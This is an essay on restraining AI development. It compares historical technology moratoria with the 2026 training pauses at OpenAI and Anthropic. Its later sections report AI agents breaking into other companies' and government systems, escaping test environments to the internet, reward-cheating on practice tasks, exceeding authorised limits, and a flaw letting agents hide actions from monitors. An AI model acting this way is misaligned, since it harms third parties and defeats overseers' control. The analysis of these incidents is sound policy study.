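| Speed up | Little, compared with the lives that better medicine would save | Low | Comes mainly from building more capable systems | Will build it anyway, and their victory would be terrible |
| Speed up only defences | Mostly lives, through misuse | Moderate, and better defences would lower it | Faster for defence than for attack | Hard to stop, but possible to defend against |
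| Leader spends its lead on safety | Mostly lives, in a failed launch | High enough for a few months to matter | Very fast once the real system exists | A few months behind |
| License systems that meet a standard | Mostly lives; people can adapt to the other losses | Different for each system, and tests can reveal it | Good enough for some systems to pass | Subject to the same law, or well behind |
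| Coordinate the pace | Lives, and institutions that need time to adapt | High | Substantial within a year or two | Willing to slow down if they can check on each other |
| Bar autonomous general systems, keep tools | Self-government, even if the systems work as intended | High, perhaps because nobody could control them | Slow for general systems, good for tools | Also afraid of losing control, and dependent on a few chipmakers |
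| Ban superintelligence worldwide, with no end date | Nearly everything | Close to certain disaster | Almost none with present methods | Will join, or will give way to force |
| Give it up for good | Something that no benefit could replace | Any level, even zero | Irrelevant | Possible to hold back indefinitely |

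## Learning from restraints already tried

Scientists and governments have held back several technologies that they thought dangerous or wrong, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their own work. None of these cases involved anything as powerful as superintelligence, but they show what kinds of restraint people accept, how long it tends to last and how outsiders find out when someone breaks it.

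### Four earlier restraints

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The halt lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment.

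The US National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar agreement into rules in 1976. Local committees reviewed experiments, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding. The institutes relaxed the rules within a few years, partly because researchers had tested the danger directly. They put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less likely to cause an infection than the virus itself. Because of the rules, a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene in 1978 had to work in a high-security laboratory in England, and it lost the race to Genentech. That young company built the gene from chemicals, which the rules hardly restricted. Patients probably lost little, since American regulators approved insulin made with Genentech's gene in 1982.

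Human reproductive cloning became a realistic possibility in 1997, when Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the one success in 277 attempts. Dozens of countries outlawed cloning a human baby, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly called for a ban in a non-binding declaration. No international inspectors enforce these bans, and the United States has no federal ban. A company linked to a religious sect claimed a birth in 2002 but never produced any proof. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has confirmed a case. People have given up little because few wanted a clone, though some countries also banned cloning embryos for medical research. But one determined scientist can break this kind of consensus. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, which most of his field considered indefensible, and the public learned of it only after they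 were born.

Nuclear testing is a closer parallel, because the states involved were rivals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958, without a treaty or inspectors, while they negotiated a ban. The halt lasted nearly three years, until September 1961, when the Soviet Union suddenly began a new series of tests that included the largest explosion ever made. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

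In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so those continued, and most of the roughly 2,000 tests in history came after the treaty. France and China didn't sign, and China kept testing in the air until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. A complete ban followed in 1996 but has never entered into force. Even so, a worldwide network of sensors now monitors for explosions, and only North Korea announced any tests between 1999 and 2025. The halt has costs, including the billions that the nuclear powers have spent on ways to check ageing weapons without exploding them.

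The Biological Weapons Convention failed for about two decades. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain led the negotiations, and the treaty took effect in 1975. It had no inspectors, and a country that suspected cheating could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. Anthrax leaked from one of its sites in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Other countries learned the scale of the programme only when scientists defected, and Russia admitted to it in 1992. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so it was complying with the treaty while its main rival violated it.

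Few people wanted a cloned baby, and most DNA researchers depended on a funder that could punish them. Superintelligence differs on both counts because companies and states want it badly and can fund it themselves. It is more like a weapon, and agreements about weapons have lasted longer where rivals could detect cheating. A large training run is easier to spot than an anthrax laboratory because it needs an enormous data centre, but harder to spot than a nuclear test in the atmosphere because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing.

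### Profitable technologies that people left alone

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the small research group AI Impacts, looks for counterexamples to the claim that people only give up technologies they don't much want. It collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harms that would mostly fall on others. This definition leaves out inventions that failed commercially or that frightened only their makers, so the cases are a fair test of whether ethical concerns can outweigh profit.

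The most valuable case is geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and says large countries and global organisations have resisted it for decades. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine.

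These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever would benefit them, but they are weaker evidence about superintelligence. Cooling the planet would also benefit countries that didn't pay for it, so no state would gain power over its rivals by doing it first. Nuclear power slowed down in some countries while France built dozens of reactors, and Britain ran a human challenge trial for Covid-19 in 2021 when most countries wouldn't. In both cases, the countries that held back suffered little harm when others went ahead. A state that gave up superintelligence might be much worse off if its rival did not.

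An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, discusses whether restraint could work for advanced AI. When it appeared, few people had studied the idea seriously, largely because people expected military and economic competition to defeat restraint. The historical record gives this expectation some support, since it contains no clear example of rival powers permanently giving up a technology that each believed would let it dominate the others.

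### Anthropic's changed pledge

A company can also promise in advance to stop. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training and releasing more dangerous models if it couldn't first put adequate safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. It explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

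Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop if its rivals are close behind and careless.

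In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause in the old pledge let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A pause would also have been a believable warning, because it would have been costly to Anthropic. If the company instead admitted to high risk in a report and carried on, the warning would attract much less attention.

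On balance they prefer the new policy, because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have kept the old promise. They also say the pledge had an unwelcome side effect, which was to give staff a reason to conclude that a model wasn't dangerous, since declaring it dangerous would have forced the company to stop. Any condition for stopping that a company judges for itself has this problem, which is a good reason to have outsiders do the judging. Dropping the pledge removed the penalty for being honest about a dangerous model, but it did so by removing most of the consequences of declaring a model dangerous.

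### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some work in 2026, though no law or pledge is known to have required it. Much of this work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well. The table lists the main cases in the order they began.

| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
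| Anthropic, April | Practice tasks that rewarded cheating, and other faults in training | All changes to its practice tasks | About a month | Faulty tasks had to be fixed and certified again |
| OpenAI, summer | Agents under test broke into another company's systems; later, signs that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August | Stronger security and monitoring, and more evidence that models behave as intended |
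| Anthropic, summer | Models gained access to real computer systems during tests | Outside hacking tests, briefly its own tests, and riskier practice tasks | Several weeks for the tasks, longer for some | Automatic blocking of escapes, new rules for outside testers, and human review of some tasks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model got onto the internet through a configuration error | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Confidence that it had additional safeguards |
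| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | The public release planned for October | Open-ended | Presumably, better results on such tests |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company wanted time to improve its safeguards | The start of training on its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for training | Enough progress on safety by January |

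Anthropic's April freeze had the clearest condition for resuming. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's staff were creating practice tasks faster than they could check them. During the freeze they found problems with over 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated these only after fixing them. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer.

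The freeze didn't solve the problem. Anthropic says that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July. To test the link, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that other models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It hadn't behaved nearly as badly before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that removing faulty tasks matters, but it doesn't show how much the freeze reduced the danger, because no ordinary model trains on such a high concentration of faulty tasks.

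OpenAI's summer pause covered more of its work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to research. Monitoring the models now adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. Smaller training runs continued throughout the hold on the largest one, so the company mostly slowed its work rather than stopping it.

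In September OpenAI again halted training of its latest models while it reviewed incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The company said it expected to have to pause again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of AI agents then tried to escape from OpenAI's test environments. Some got out, moved between systems and reached the live internet, so the company repaired the flaws they had used. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred.

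OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported in late September, affected the public more than it affected research. OpenAI could still study and use the model internally, so the decision reduced the risk of customers misusing the model more than the risk of the model escaping.

*Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026) reports that Anthropic used its November delay to move staff to safety work and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. The company said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety could keep up.

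### What rivals did

Rivals didn't formally join any of these pauses when they began. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it wouldn't need one for its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that two weeks later Anthropic revealed it had paused some riskier training and tests. The two statements aren't strictly contradictory, since the first was about whole models and the second about particular kinds of work. But for part of that summer both leading companies had pauses in place, and outsiders knew only about OpenAI's.

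Amodei had already called for the whole industry to slow down when OpenAI stopped training in September, but Anthropic didn't delay its own training until November, weeks after OpenAI had resumed. Anthropic's pause on general releases did resemble OpenAI's decision two months earlier to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The two companies seem more likely to have been reacting to similar problems than coordinating, though each may have found it easier to hold back after the other had.

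Trump didn't ask the other companies to follow. When reporters asked him about AI in September, he said the United States was leading China, so it wouldn't slow down.

### Telling whether a pause is working

A pause has worked if restarting development is less dangerous than continuing would have been. To show this, a developer needs to run the same test before and after the pause, and outsiders need to be able to check the result.

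OpenAI published promising figures when it restarted its largest run. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes very hard tasks that might lead models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But this compares two different models on a test that OpenAI designed and ran itself, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pause. The restarted run was also for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently. A later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its limits, though OpenAI had praised its predecessor for doing so.

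A model can pass every test and still be dangerous. If a model attacked in 1% of such tests, it would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 of them without an attack. A company that gave this model a million similar tasks a year could expect 10,000 attacks. Real work offers fewer temptations than these tests, but a model might also pass only because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but they will help only if the next problem is similar.

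Outside checks on OpenAI's September pause were incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so the public had no chance to question the decision before it took effect.

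The other main sign of success is that rivals join, provided they stop comparable work and let others check that they have. A joint statement in favour of a slower pace is weak evidence on its own, and so is a pause that only moves the work elsewhere. The Harvard team took its insulin experiment to England, and an AI company could shift a training run to a subsidiary abroad or lose its researchers to a competitor that was still training. An observer should therefore watch when the best system anywhere reaches a given level of ability, because a delay at one company may not change that date.

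A pause is likely to fail if nobody has said what would end it. OpenAI's condition in September was that it be confident in its safeguards, and a company under pressure can become confident quickly. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than wait for a fixed period. This is sensible if somebody writes the standards down first. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long these efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned. If verification is very hard, market pressure may determine when they end.

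A pause with no clear condition for ending it could also go on forever. Anthropic's November delay could become an example if there were a new reason to wait each January. An extension is easier to defend when the developer keeps the original test and can say which parts are still unmet. For instance, some of Anthropic's practice tasks were still paused at the end of August because they needed human review or an updated detector. Developers who raise the standard every time they are about to meet it should have to show that they have learned of a new danger. The American institutes, by contrast, lowered their standards for recombinant DNA when experiments showed less danger than scientists had feared.

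### What a few short pauses leave untested

The pauses of 2026 show that a leading company can survive a pause. OpenAI stopped twice in three months and Anthropic delayed a new model soon after selling shares to the public, and both remain in business. The pauses also gave engineers time to find serious flaws. But the companies chose what to pause, when to pause and when to start again, so they could pick pauses they expected to survive.

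None of the training pauses lasted long enough to test what happens when a rival catches up. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of the next, and both normally advance at the same speed. If the leader stops for six weeks, the world's best system arrives six weeks late and the leader is still ahead. If it stops for a year, its rival takes the lead after three months, so the best system is delayed by only three months. Pausing for longer than the leader's advantage adds no further delay unless the rival stops too, and an 11-day pause is too short to show whether it would.

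Investors may also tolerate a six-week pause more readily than a six-year one. Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for new models instead of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended, which UNN attributes to the pressure on laboratories to keep releasing products. Anthropic's shares had already fallen below their offer price the week before the announcement. A long pause imposed on every company might be easier to bear than a short one that a company takes alone, because no competitor could profit from it. But that depends on enforcement, and voluntary pauses don't test enforcement because a company that ends one early breaks no law.

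Some of the harms and benefits of a long pause would take years to appear. In two weeks, few unused chips can pile up, a displaced surgeon can't retrain, legislators can't write a law, and inspectors can't learn to monitor another country's data centres. Good behaviour at the start of a pause is also weak evidence of how the parties will behave later. Judged by the number of Soviet explosions, the nuclear test halt of 1958 would have looked like a success for its first 33 months, before the Soviet Union resumed testing.
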